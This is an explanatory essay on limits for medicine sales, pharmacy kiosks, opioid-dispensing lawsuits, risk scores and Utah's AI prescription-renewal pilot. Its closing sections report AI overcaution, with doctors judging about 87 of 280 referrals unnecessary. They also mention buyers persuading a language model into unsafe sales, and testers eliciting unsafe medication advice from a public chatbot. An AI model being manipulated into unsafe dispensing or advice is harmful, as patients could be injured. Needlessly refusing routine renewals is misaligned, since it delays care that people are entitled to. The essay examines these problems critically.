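Unlike drinks tallies, limits on some medicines apply across all the shops a buyer uses. Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant in cold and allergy remedies, and criminals can use it to make methamphetamine, a highly addictive stimulant. *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* describes the federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which requires shops to keep the products behind the counter and ask for identification, and limits each buyer to 9 grams a month. A paper logbook cannot enforce that limit, because a buyer who has reached it at one pharmacy can start again at the next.

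The National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx) connects the logbooks. In North Carolina, according to WRAL's *Panel hears good, bad news on meth*, the pharmacy ran the customer's ID through the database, which added up that person's purchases in every participating store, including those in other states. If the customer had already bought 3.6 grams that day or 9 grams that month, the till received a message to stop the sale. A vending cabinet could query the same database, but it would also need to check that the ID belonged to the person holding it.

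GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the system recorded 15.5 million purchases in 11 states in 2011 and blocked about 435,000 more, just under 3% of all attempts. Equifax's *MethCheck*, an advertisement for the software, gives a figure of more than 24 million blocked sales since 2009. These figures show that the database enforces the limit, but not how many of the blocked buyers were making drugs, how many were buying for a household with several colds, or whether the drug makers got the medicine some other way.

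Many buyers evidently evaded the limits on pseudoephedrine, which is used to make methamphetamine. GAO counted the methamphetamine laboratories, dump sites and equipment that police reported in the three states that had tracked sales electronically the longest. Kentucky's total rose from 442 in 2008, the year tracking began there, to 1,758 in 2011. Tennessee's rose from 903 in 2006 to 2,326, and Oklahoma's from 223 to 1,006. GAO attributed the increases partly to a new small-scale way of making the drug and partly to organisers who recruited groups of people, each of whom bought no more than the legal amount. Others used false documents, including at least eight people in one Tennessee case who used more than 70 false IDs over nine months. The system blocked only one of their purchases.

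But rising counts don't prove that tracking failed. The database also helps police find laboratories, which would raise the number reported, and nobody knows how many laboratories there would have been without tracking. The Tennessee Comptroller of the Treasury (2014) found no conclusive relationship in later figures between particular controls and reported laboratories. In Queensland, Australia, a similar pharmacy system began in November 2005. *Pharmaceutical sales of pseudoephedrine* (2017) analysed 16 years of police records there and found a fall in production offences small enough to be chance, no effect on possession, and a rise in recorded supply offences. Its conclusion that tracking "can reduce" domestic production is stronger than those results support.

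Blocking a sale can also deprive police of a lead. Police in Indiana and Tennessee told GAO that their earlier systems had let people exceed the limit and then reported them, giving officers an offence to investigate and grounds for a search warrant. Once the till blocked the sale, there was no offence. Operators setting any quantity limit face a smaller version of this choice, and the obvious compromise is to refuse the sale and record the attempt.

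The earlier, simpler restrictions have better evidence behind them. States introduced their own rules on over-the-counter sales at different times before the federal act, so researchers could compare states with and without them. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, estimated that these rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories operating in a state by 36%.

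In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray reviewed 26 studies of controls on the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, and judged 14 of 37 controls effective. Controls on retail sales worked in 7 of 25 cases, and controls on wholesale trade in 5 of 10. The numbers are small, but they fit the reasons the review gives for failure, including that controls focused on small-scale producers and that suppliers found other sources.

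### Paracetamol packs in Britain

Britain limits sales of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) without identifying buyers. Since September 1998, ordinary shops may sell packs of no more than 16 tablets and pharmacies packs of no more than 32. Guidance from 2009 suggests that shops sell at most two packs at a time. A self-checkout can enforce this by counting the packs in the basket, but it has no record of what the customer bought yesterday. The limit is meant to reduce deaths and liver damage from overdoses. Many people overdose on impulse with whatever is in the house, and smaller packs usually mean there is less to take.

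Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, counted deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales in each quarter from 1993 to 2009, and compared the deaths after the change with the number predicted by extending the earlier trend. Over the 11 years following the change there were 765 fewer deaths than predicted, a reduction of 43%. A more conservative calculation, which did not assume that deaths would have kept rising, gave a reduction of 36%. Registrations for liver transplants because of paracetamol were 61% lower than predicted.

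Other factors may explain part of this. Suicides by every method were falling, and deaths from other drugs fell by 25%, but without the sudden drop that paracetamol showed in 1998, and adjusting for them hardly changed the result. Hospitals also became better at treating paracetamol poisoning, though Gunnell and colleagues point out that gradual improvements would not produce a sudden drop. Their own check weakens that argument a little, because the drop disappeared and only a downward trend remained when they moved the starting point to January 1998, by which time manufacturers had begun changing the packs. The fall in transplant registrations was also not statistically significant under the conservative calculation.

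Hospital visits for paracetamol overdoses in Oxford averaged 567 a year before the change and 602 after it. If the limit worked, it made overdoses less dangerous rather than less common. *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* is more sceptical, and reports that two Scottish studies found no change. It suggests that poor enforcement may be the reason, since in a London study three years after the change, 46% of overdose patients had bought tablets in ways that went against the spirit of the rules. Software at a self-checkout would at least apply the limit every time.

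Ireland offers a partial test of stricter limits because its paracetamol packs are smaller and customers may buy only one per transaction. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* found that overdoses were smaller in Ireland than in England among women aged 35 and over, but did not differ in other groups. People in Ireland more often used the equivalent of several packs. The study could not establish whether Irish shops were ignoring the one-pack rule or the patients differed.

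A limit at the till also doesn't directly affect medicine that people already have. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* (Brand, Bale and colleagues, 2024) found that 77% of 127 patients at an Oxford hospital had used tablets from home. Those who had bought the tablets for the purpose more often needed treatment with the antidote, so sales limits are relevant to a minority of cases, but these tend to be more serious. The paper recommends safer storage at home and smaller packs, and notes that Britain's limits are the largest among European countries that have such laws.

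### Taking the product off open sale

Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went beyond per-buyer limits by requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine. This makes it harder to evade the limits by recruiting a group of buyers, because each recruit would need a doctor's agreement as well as an ID. In Mississippi, reported methamphetamine laboratories fell by 66% from their peak, to about 321 in 2011. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared the state with a weighted combination of other states designed to resemble it, and estimated that the law removed 2,291 small laboratories in two years, a reduction of 65%. They found no effect on the price of methamphetamine, which suggests that supply from elsewhere replaced the lost production.

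The Oregon figures are harder to interpret. The number of laboratories there had already fallen by nearly 63% from its peak before the prescription rule began, and neighbouring states without such a rule also saw large falls between 2005 and 2011, of 94% in Washington and 76% in California. GAO's statistical model still linked the rule to a fall of more than 90%. *Changing over-the-counter ephedrine and pseudoephedrine products* (2012) concluded that Oregon had too few laboratories left for the rule to make much difference, but that Mississippi's rule had a substantial effect. GAO attributed the disagreement to differences in the models and the dates of the data. It added that police may have reported fewer laboratories everywhere in 2011 because federal money for cleaning them up was unavailable from February to October.

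People could still drive to the next state. After Mississippi's neighbours joined the database, it recorded more than 172,000 purchases in those states with Mississippi IDs, some of them presumably to treat colds. Alabama responded by requiring a prescription from residents of any state that required one at home. A till can apply this rule by checking the address on the buyer's ID.

The stricter rule also burdened ordinary patients. GAO estimated that sales and prescriptions of pseudoephedrine in Mississippi fell from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011, excluding Walmart, which did not report its sales. Some of the lost sales would have supplied illegal laboratories, but others would have gone to people with blocked noses. The usual substitute, phenylephrine, appears to work less well, according to *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording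 requirements*. Mississippi dropped the prescription rule in 2022. The Commercial Dispatch's *Some citizens, pharmacists have reservations about over-the-counter pseudoephedrine* (2022) quotes a student with chronic sinus trouble who had been getting a prescription every other month.

By then the case for the rule had weakened for another reason. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* reports that most methamphetamine in the United States now comes from large producers in Mexico, who mostly use other chemicals. American laboratories cannot match their quantity or quality, and seizures of these laboratories have dropped steeply. Any recent fall in seizures is therefore weak evidence of what either the database or a prescription rule achieved.

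A per-buyer limit is the better choice for an operator when most buyers have a legitimate need and the harm comes from accumulated purchases, provided that the machine can identify buyers and share its counts with other sellers. Where one ordinary purchase can be fatal, as families allege in lawsuits against Amazon over a toxic chemical, a quantity limit does not prevent the harm. The seller then has to decide whether to sell the product to the public through an unattended machine or website.

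## Checks before a machine releases a medicine

Limits on packs or ounces are the same for every buyer, but a medicine that suits one patient can injure another who is allergic to it or already takes something that reacts with it. Someone therefore has to check that the drug suits the patient before a kiosk releases it. In the United States this is still a pharmacist's job, although the pharmacist may be in another city and software does much of the preparation.

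In October 2025, Amazon announced that it would put pharmacy kiosks in Los Angeles clinics run by One Medical, the primary-care company it owns (Amazon, 2025). Amazon Pharmacy now also lists clinics in the San Francisco and Seattle areas. Each kiosk can hold hundreds of medicines, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon Pharmacy to roll out kiosks dispensing prescriptions at One Medical offices*. The kiosks stock common drugs such as antibiotics, inhalers and blood-pressure tablets, but no controlled substances or drugs that need refrigeration.

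### One prescription, step by step

Suppose a 60-year-old woman goes to one of these clinics with a chest infection, and the doctor prescribes clarithromycin, an antibiotic. She already takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug she gets from a supermarket pharmacy. Together the two drugs can cause severe muscle damage, so doctors are not supposed to prescribe them at the same time.

When the doctor writes the prescription, the clinic's software shows whether the kiosk stocks the drug. The patient asks the doctor to send the prescription to Amazon Pharmacy, opens an account if she doesn't have one, chooses kiosk pickup in the app and pays. Software can stop the sale at this point for simple reasons, such as an empty slot in the machine. Amazon then offers to deliver the medicine instead.

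The pharmacist's review comes next. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Automated Drug Delivery System (ADDS) Self-Assessment*, a draft checklist from June 2026, requires a pharmacist licensed in California to perform every clinical part of the process. As in Colorado, the pharmacist must check the patient's profile for possible harmful reactions before authorising each release. Software normally compares the new drug with the profile first and lists possible problems for the pharmacist. Amazon told a reporter that its kiosks release nothing until checks for interactions, allergies and dosing are complete (Contino, 2025, *Amazon will soon offer vending machines for prescription drugs*).

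The pharmacist checks whether the dose is too high for the patient's age or kidney function, and whether the drug could interact with another she takes, as clarithromycin does with simvastatin. The pharmacist also checks whether she already takes the same drug under a different brand name, which is easy to miss when two doctors prescribe for the same pain.

This review depends on a complete and accurate profile. The woman may have opened her account ten minutes earlier, and if she forgot to list the simvastatin, the software and the pharmacist may both miss the interaction. A pharmacy that has served her for years would have the simvastatin on record. Any new pharmacy has the same weakness, but a kiosk in a clinic attracts new customers when they are ill and in a hurry. A sensible operator would have the app ask for her other medicines before it accepts payment, and would use the clinic's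 own list where the law and the patient allow it.

In a clinic, if the pharmacist spots the interaction and refuses the prescription as written, the doctor is still in the building and can choose another antibiotic while the patient waits, so the patient may still leave with treatment.

The pharmacist also has to decide whether the patient should use the kiosk. California requires each pharmacy to set written criteria for which drugs and patients are suitable, and a pharmacist must find that the patient meets them before the first delivery. A patient who can't follow a consultation on a screen might need the drug but be unsuitable for the kiosk.

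At the kiosk the patient scans a QR code from her phone. This shows only that she has the code, so it is weaker evidence of identity than a match between her face and an ID. California also allows the machine to release a patient's drugs to her agent, so a husband acting as her agent may collect them, but a thief with her unlocked phone could collect them too. For kiosks that serve clinics in a federal discount-drug programme, the state requires a camera wherever access depends on a password. The camera must photograph whoever uses the machine, and the pharmacy must keep the picture for at least 180 days.

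A remote pharmacist then makes a second check, using a camera inside the machine to confirm that the right pack is about to come out. Picking the pack is the easiest part to automate. The company Queue says its autonomous system can fill a prescription from a range of 250 common medicines in under 60 seconds, according to PYMNTS's *First Fully Robotic Pharmacy Fills a Prescription in Under 60 Seconds* (2026). But a fast robot makes the pharmacist's review the slowest step, and therefore the one a company in a hurry is most likely to shorten.

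The machine should also check that the pack size matches the prescription. IDStewardship, a website about the careful use of antibiotics, warns that machines could add to misuse because patients keep leftover tablets or share them. Some machines in urgent-care centres stock an antibiotic in more than one pack size, such as three days or ten days of ciprofloxacin. If a doctor prescribes five days and the machine holds only ten-day packs, the software should treat the drug as out of stock.

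The patient may have to talk to a pharmacist before the machine releases the drug. California requires this conversation, by video, for a first supply. Some states require counselling in person for certain classes of drug, according to Youssef's *Pharmacy Kiosks at the Point of Care*, a law firm's guide. Software can keep the drawer shut until the pharmacist confirms the conversation took place.

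Afterwards the pharmacy has to keep a record. The Colorado Revised Statutes require the record to name the pharmacist who verified the dosage, and to include the directions for use and any counselling. California requires a log of everyone who opens the system and every drug that goes in or out. Both provisions concern drugs that reached the machine, so a prescription the pharmacist rejected might not appear in either record. Operators should also log rejected prescriptions, with the reason, because a pattern of them may be the first sign of a dangerous prescriber.

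| Step | Software | Pharmacist | Grounds for stopping the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Checks stock, insurance and payment | None needed unless the prescription is unclear | Drug not stocked; drug the kiosk may not hold; wrong pack size |
| Review | Lists possible interactions, allergies, duplicates and dose problems | Judges them, calls the prescriber, authorises release | Unsafe dose or combination; patient unsuitable for the kiosk |
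| Identity | Matches the code to one patient's order | Helps if the match fails | Wrong or expired code |
| Counselling | Connects the video and holds the drug | Talks to the patient | Required consultation has not happened; patient reveals a new problem |
| Release | Picks and labels the pack | Checks the pack by camera | Wrong or damaged pack |
| Record | Logs the transaction | Confirms the clinical entries | None; the record serves later review |

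### The argument over Amazon's kiosks

The National Community Pharmacists Association, which represents independent pharmacies, objects that the kiosks reduce care to a transaction. Kiosk Marketplace's *Pharmacy group pushes back against prescription kiosks* (2026) reports the association's doubts about whether patients would consistently seek out a pharmacist on a screen. Its chief executive, Douglas Hoey, told Contino that a sick person does not want to "go through a phone tree" before getting medicine. He also said that a kiosk would run out of stock as snack machines do, but that the patient needs the drug.

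Amazon replies that a licensed pharmacist reviews every prescription, just as one would at a pharmacy counter, and that patients can reach a pharmacist by video or telephone. It rejects the term "vending machine". It argues for the machines on the grounds that nearly a third of American prescriptions are never filled, and that a patient who leaves the clinic with the medicine has one less trip to make.

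The association represents competitors, which is a reason to judge its argument on the merits rather than by the job titles of the people making it. Its worry about counselling has little force for a first supply in California, where the law requires counselling. It has more force for later supplies, and in states where a patient can press a button to skip the advice. An operator could measure the problem by comparing how often patients talk to a pharmacist at the kiosk and at a counter serving similar patients.

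Amazon's point about unfilled prescriptions also needs qualifying. Fierce Healthcare reports that more than a quarter of prescriptions go unfilled each year because of cost. A kiosk doesn't make a drug cheaper, but it may still help, since the app shows the price while the patient can ask the doctor for a less expensive alternative.

The strongest objection is that a kiosk's stock may influence what doctors prescribe. Doctors can see which drugs it holds and may choose one that is available immediately over a slightly better one that arrives tomorrow. Youssef therefore recommends that clinics set clear rules on prescribing. He adds that a pharmacy that gains from such steering could violate the federal Anti-Kickback Statute, which forbids rewarding referrals paid for by government health programmes. Amazon stocks each kiosk according to what that clinic's doctors already prescribe, which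 should limit the distortion at first. But if doctors then start to favour the stocked drugs, the next stock list will reflect that change. Comparing a clinic's prescriptions before and after its kiosk arrives would show whether this happens.

### The duty not to fill a bad prescription

Amazon avoids one of the pharmacist's most difficult duties by keeping controlled substances out of its machines. Under the federal rule *Purpose of issue of prescription* (21 CFR 1306.04), a prescription for a controlled substance is valid only if a practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice. The rule makes the prescriber responsible for this, but adds that "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription". It also extends the penalties to anyone who knowingly fills an order that does not meet this standard.

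A genuine signature is not enough, because a real, licensed doctor may be running a "pill mill", a practice that sells prescriptions to people who have no medical need for the drugs. Pharmacists have to look for warning signs, called red flags, and may not fill a prescription until they have investigated and resolved any they find. According to the Justice Department's *Consolidated Complaint in Intervention* (2024) against the pharmacy chain CVS, the red flags in the cases it describes included very high doses, repeated requests for early refills and patients going from doctor to doctor. Another was the "trinity", an opioid painkiller taken with a benzodiazepine (a sedative) and a muscle relaxant.

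Software finds some of these signs better than a busy pharmacist. It can detect an early refill by comparing dates, and a trinity by checking a patient's prescriptions against three lists of drugs. Other signs depend on seeing who comes to the counter. The complaint describes a prescriber who routinely collected controlled substances for his patients and paid for them himself. A clerk would recognize him after a few visits. A kiosk that accepts a code would record each collection as valid, unless the operator had programmed it to flag a payment card used for many patients.

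Software can't resolve most of the red flags it finds. A high dose may be right for a patient with advanced cancer, and a refill may be early because the patient is about to travel. Someone has to phone the doctor or ask the patient. Where kiosks are allowed to hold controlled substances, as some are in Colorado, the pharmacist who authorises the release still has to do this, and the machine should keep the drawer shut until the pharmacist has finished.

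### What the government alleged against the chains

Between 2020 and 2025 the Justice Department sued the three largest American retail pharmacy chains, Walmart, Walgreens and CVS, alleging that they had filled invalid prescriptions. All three cases ended in settlements, so no court has decided whether the allegations were true.

The Walmart case, filed in December 2020, is the most instructive for anyone designing a refusal system because pharmacists were already refusing prescriptions. The government alleged that they had sent the company thousands of "refusal-to-fill" forms about prescribers they suspected, but that the compliance team did not act on them and other Walmart pharmacies went on filling prescriptions from the same doctors. DEA's *Walmart Agrees to Pay $50 Million for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions* (2026) quotes an email in which a director said managers'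 time was better spent on "[d]riving sales and patient awareness" than on analysing the reports.

Walmart settled for $50 million on 28 August 2026, and Mealey's *Walmart Agrees To Pay $50M To End Alleged CSA Violations* (2026) reports that the Delaware federal court ordered the case closed. The company also agreed to monitor its pharmacies' dispensing patterns, open a hotline for staff and patients, and set up a process for evaluating suspect prescribers.

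Walgreens agreed in April 2025 to pay at least $300 million, a few months after the complaint. The government alleged that the company had filled millions of invalid prescriptions and pressed pharmacists to work too quickly to confirm that they were legitimate (Los Angeles Times, *Walgreens agrees to pay at least $300 million in opioid settlement*, 2025). The amount was based on what Walgreens could afford, and the company will owe another $50 million if it is sold, merged or transferred before its 2032 financial year (Fox Business, *Walgreens to pay up to $350M for filling illegal opioid prescriptions*).

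The CVS complaint, which began with a former employee's whistleblower suit in 2019, describes working conditions in the most detail. It alleged that CVS set staffing so low and speed targets so high that pharmacists could not do what the law required. One pharmacist wrote of having less than a minute to judge a prescription's accuracy, safety and interactions. CVS allegedly rejected a checklist for certain high-risk opioids after calculating that it would cost $11 million in labour. It also allegedly barred individual pharmacies from refusing all of a particular doctor's prescriptions, even when its own staff had identified the doctor as a pill mill. The Justice Department's *Nationwide Lawsuit Filed in Rhode Island Alleging CVS Knowingly Dispensed Controlled Substances* adds that the company prevented pharmacists from warning one another about certain prescribers.

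CVS disputed these claims and in April 2025 asked the court to dismiss most of them, arguing that the government had not shown that the doctors behind more than 9,500 prescriptions had written them unlawfully, as Gavin (2025) reported for the Boston Globe. It had also complained of being held to "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards". On 13 October 2026 it settled for $315 million without admitting wrongdoing. ABC News' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle case over opioid prescriptions* (2026) reports that CVS must add safeguards for controlled substances.

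The company's complaint about vague standards is partly fair. No regulation fixes the dose at which an opioid prescription stops being legitimate, and a chain that let every pharmacist blacklist doctors would leave some patients unable to fill their prescriptions. But the strongest allegations concerned warnings that staff had already written down, so they did not depend on a fine judgement. The operator of a network of kiosks therefore has to make sure that a refusal at one machine is reported to the pharmacists who review prescriptions for all the others, and that somebody with authority reads the reports. A central system makes this easy, and it also makes it hard for the operator to argue later that nobody knew about the warnings.

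### Risk scores and patients in pain

One response to this pressure is to have software score the patient. American states run prescription drug monitoring programmes, which are databases of the controlled substances that pharmacies dispense. Bamboo Health's NarxCare uses these records to give each patient scores from 000 to 999 for opioids, sedatives and stimulants, and a separate score for the risk of overdose. The scores rise with the amount of the drug, the number of prescribers and pharmacies, and the overlap between prescriptions. Recent records count for more than old ones.

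There is limited evidence that such scores identify the right people. *Validation and threshold identification of a prescription drug monitoring program clinical opioid risk metric* (Cochran et al., 2021) compared the opioid score with pharmacy customers' answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire on drug use and found reasonable agreement. But the questionnaire records only what people are willing to admit, and a person can overdose without ever having misused a drug. In its 2022 guideline on prescribing opioids, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that scores from these databases had not been validated against outcomes such as overdose, and told clinicians not to let them replace their own judgement.

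Even a fairly good risk score would mislead a pharmacist who treated it as a verdict, because when few patients are in danger, most of those it flags may be safe. An intoxication detector in a quiet hotel lobby mostly stops sober people for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 1,000 patients collecting opioids are in real danger, and that a score flags 80% of them and 15% of everybody else. It would flag 24 patients in danger and about 146 who were not, so roughly six in seven flags would be wrong.

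Wrong flags also affect some patients more than others. Someone with a complicated illness may get prescriptions from several specialists and fill them at whichever pharmacy has stock. Szalavitz (2021), in *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?*, describes a woman with endometriosis whose hospital stopped her opioids and sent her home, and whose gynaecologist then dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report. She eventually worked out that the database had listed her dogs' prescriptions under her name. Oliva (2022), in *Dosing Discrimination*, argues that the software's inputs penalise women, racial minorities and people with complex conditions, and that regulators should treat the software more strictly.

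One patient's story cannot show how often this happens, and doctors and pharmacists refused patients with chronic pain before the scores existed. Refusing to dispense can also put a patient at risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2019 that suddenly stopping opioids in patients who are physically dependent on them had led to serious withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide.

A dispenser should therefore never use such a score to block a release automatically. It can reasonably use one to decide which prescriptions a pharmacist examines first, provided that the pharmacist sees the entries behind the number. A pharmacist who sees two vets in a list of prescribers can tell in seconds that some of the drugs were probably for a pet, which a score of 650 alone would not show. Releasing a drug despite a high score should not require a longer justification than withholding it.

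### Drugs sold after a digital self-check

All of these checks assume a prescription. American law has traditionally allowed a drug to be sold without one only if ordinary buyers can tell from the label whether it suits them and how to take it. That excludes many useful drugs, including cholesterol-lowering statins, whose suitability depends on the buyer's blood tests, other illnesses and other medicines.

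The FDA's December 2024 rule, *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use*, lets a manufacturer apply to sell a drug without a prescription if buyers must first do something more than read the label, such as answer questions in an app. The manufacturer has to show that a label alone would not be enough, and that with the extra step people choose and use the drug correctly without a doctor. It is also responsible for making the step work in practice and must report failures to the FDA. The same drug can remain available on prescription for people who fail the check.

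Unlike the Amazon kiosk, a vending cabinet has no pharmacist to read the buyer's profile or authorise the release. The questionnaire is the only review, and it relies entirely on the buyer's answers.

The main evidence that this can work comes from the Technology-Assisted Cholesterol Trial in Consumers, led by Steven Nissen of the Cleveland Clinic and published in 2024. AstraZeneca, which makes the statin rosuvastatin, paid for it. People entered their age, cholesterol, blood pressure, illnesses and medicines into a web application, which estimated their risk of heart disease and checked for reasons not to take the drug. Those who qualified could order a low dose, 5 milligrams a day, and kept using the application for six months. Clinicians separately judged whether each person should have been taking the drug.

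Of the 1,196 people who received the drug, 90.7% initially made the choice that the clinicians would have made, and about 110 did not. When the researchers took into account what participants did later, agreement rose to 98.1%, leaving about 23 who differed. Participants' LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, fell by 35.5% on average, close to what doctors would expect from that dose, which suggests that most of them took the tablets.

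These are good results for a questionnaire, but wrongly accepting someone can do more harm than wrongly refusing them. A man who takes an interacting drug may be harmed if the application accepts him, whereas a woman who is refused a drug that would benefit her can still see a doctor, although she may not bother. A figure for people who received the drug helps measure wrongful acceptances but is little help in measuring wrongful refusals, because suitable people who were turned away never received it. The trial also guarded against mistakes in a way that a shop would not, because volunteers knew that clinicians would look at their answers.

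Ordinary buyers have a reason to lie that the volunteers lacked. If the application rejects someone for liver disease, she can start again and leave the disease out. Software can make this harder by storing the first answers given under an account or payment card and sending the buyer to a pharmacist if later answers differ. It shouldn't lock her out, because people also change answers to correct honest mistakes, such as typing a cholesterol reading in the wrong units.

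The FDA had approved no drug with such a condition when it issued the rule, and a successful trial does not by itself change a drug's legal status. Each drug must be approved with its own questionnaire. Anyone planning to sell a statin from a cabinet should first check the agency's current list of approved products. Until a nonprescription version is listed, selling one from a machine requires a prescription and a pharmacist, as at any other pharmacy kiosk.

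## Letting a language model decide

The cholesterol application in the statin trial accepted only the kinds of answer its makers had planned for. A language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to reply in ordinary sentences, can also handle unexpected answers. If a patient types that she stopped her blood-pressure tablets for a week because they made her dizzy, the model can reply with questions about when the dizziness began and whether she fell, and then direct her to a doctor.

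Buyers may be able to talk a language model into an unsafe sale. A self-serve beer tap that cuts off a customer's wristband at 32 ounces can't be persuaded to pour more, but someone buying medicine could tell a language model that her doctor had approved a higher dose, and the model might believe her. Customers persuade bartenders too, but a story that works on one bartender may fail on the next, while a story that works on a model will probably work wherever the same model runs.

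### Renewing a prescription in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system handle routine prescription renewals. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, covers Doctronic, a New York telehealth company. Doctronic's AI may renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose.

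Suppose a man is running out of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. He opens an account, and an outside company verifies his identity. He photographs the bottle, and software reads the label and checks that the name on it is his. The system then queries Surescripts, a national prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription at a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor.

The chatbot takes his history only after that, asking why he takes the drug, whether it is working, what side effects he has had, what else he takes, and whether he has had new illnesses or recent blood tests. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or hands the case to a doctor. He can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist, who still carries out the usual review, can see that the renewal came from an AI and send it back.

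The permitted list has about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes tablets and blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists the exclusions as controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Despite the last exclusion, the list already included four drugs for which the office proposed, in the same memo, that the system should require laboratory results before renewal. It would require up-to-date results for apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, and a recent blood test for the diuretic chlorthalidone.

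The office has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache tablets. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had worried about flecainide.

### How the checks loosen

Under the original agreement, a doctor would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would check every renewal after it reached the pharmacy, and from then on they would check 5–10% a month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a later change, under which each group of medicines must reach 250 prescriptions before it can move to the second phase, and the office must still approve the move. This is an improvement, because under the old rule blood thinners could have moved out of advance review after only a handful of cases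 if most of the first 250 requests had been for statins and blood-pressure tablets.

The later phases may involve less checking than the agreement suggests. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company would check only 10% of cases. In August 2026, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Its initial 12-month term ran to October 2026, and continuing the pilot after that required a new decision from the state.

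### What the doctors disagreed with

The latest published figures from Utah's AI prescribing pilot cover the first five months. Per 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing 720 and referred 280 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors approved about 655 of the 720. They wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 65, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor usually thought the information for those 65 was sufficient, which left about 22 renewals that neither doctor found appropriate. Doctors considered about 87 of the 280 referrals overcautious.

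The State of Utah presented this favourably in its slides, noting that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. But the figures probably make the system look better than it is. A second doctor looked at renewals that the first had questioned, which could only raise the approval rate. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about fainting, a doctor reading its notes might not have noticed the omission. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could resolve some of these doubts if its reviewers contact patients or see their full medical records.

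Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, which would spare some of the 87 patients an unnecessary wait. But unless the AI also became better at telling safe renewals from unsafe ones, it would approve some of the 193 cases that doctors agreed it should have stopped, just as loosening the cut-off on a drunkenness detector allows more sales to drunk customers. The office said it was not rushing to reduce overcaution.

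About three months after the launch, the office said in a status update on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The company had rated the risk from its AI's disagreements with doctors as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". A doctor had authorised every prescription in that period, so the record reflects the AI and the doctor together. Even if the AI had worked alone, a few months without a reported injury would be weak evidence of its safety.

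### Unsafe advice and unsafe releases

Outside testers got Doctronic's public chatbot to produce unsafe medication advice. Matt Pavelle, the company's other co-founder, replied in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* that such text "doesn’t authorize a prescription". He said the renewal system is built differently from the chatbot. It identifies the drug from the patient's records, checks the dose against an outside clinical database, and cannot renew a drug that isn't on the approved list, whatever text the chatbot produces.

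The state's review concluded that the pilot's guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users", and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. The phrase "typical users" leaves out people who set out to cheat. The testers did not examine the renewal system itself, so their result neither supports nor contradicts Pavelle's account of it.

His distinction between text and prescriptions is sound but incomplete. A system that cannot release a drug based on a conversation is much safer than one that can. But advice can hurt a patient even when the system releases nothing, because someone with a full bottle at home may follow a wrong instruction to take more. A separate release rule does not prevent this, so the operator also has to limit what the model discusses.

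### The physicians' objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years, and complained that nobody had consulted the board. Its chairman, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state replied the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that doctors were reviewing every renewal and that it could cancel the agreement. It did not suspend the pilot, but has since set up a joint working group with the board.

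The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, made a more precise objection in June, arguing that agreement between the AI and doctors does not by itself show that the AI is safe to work alone, because the AI may miss something important that the comparison doesn't detect. The college also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. That could affect Utah's figures, since a doctor who starts from a recommendation to renew may look less hard for reasons to refuse. Doctronic could measure the effect by having doctors decide some cases before they see the AI's recommendation.

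Others worry about how the system will change as the phases progress. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that human review would become occasional. Mello (2026), in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted system without the scrutiny it first received. Pavelle has already said that the company hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe.

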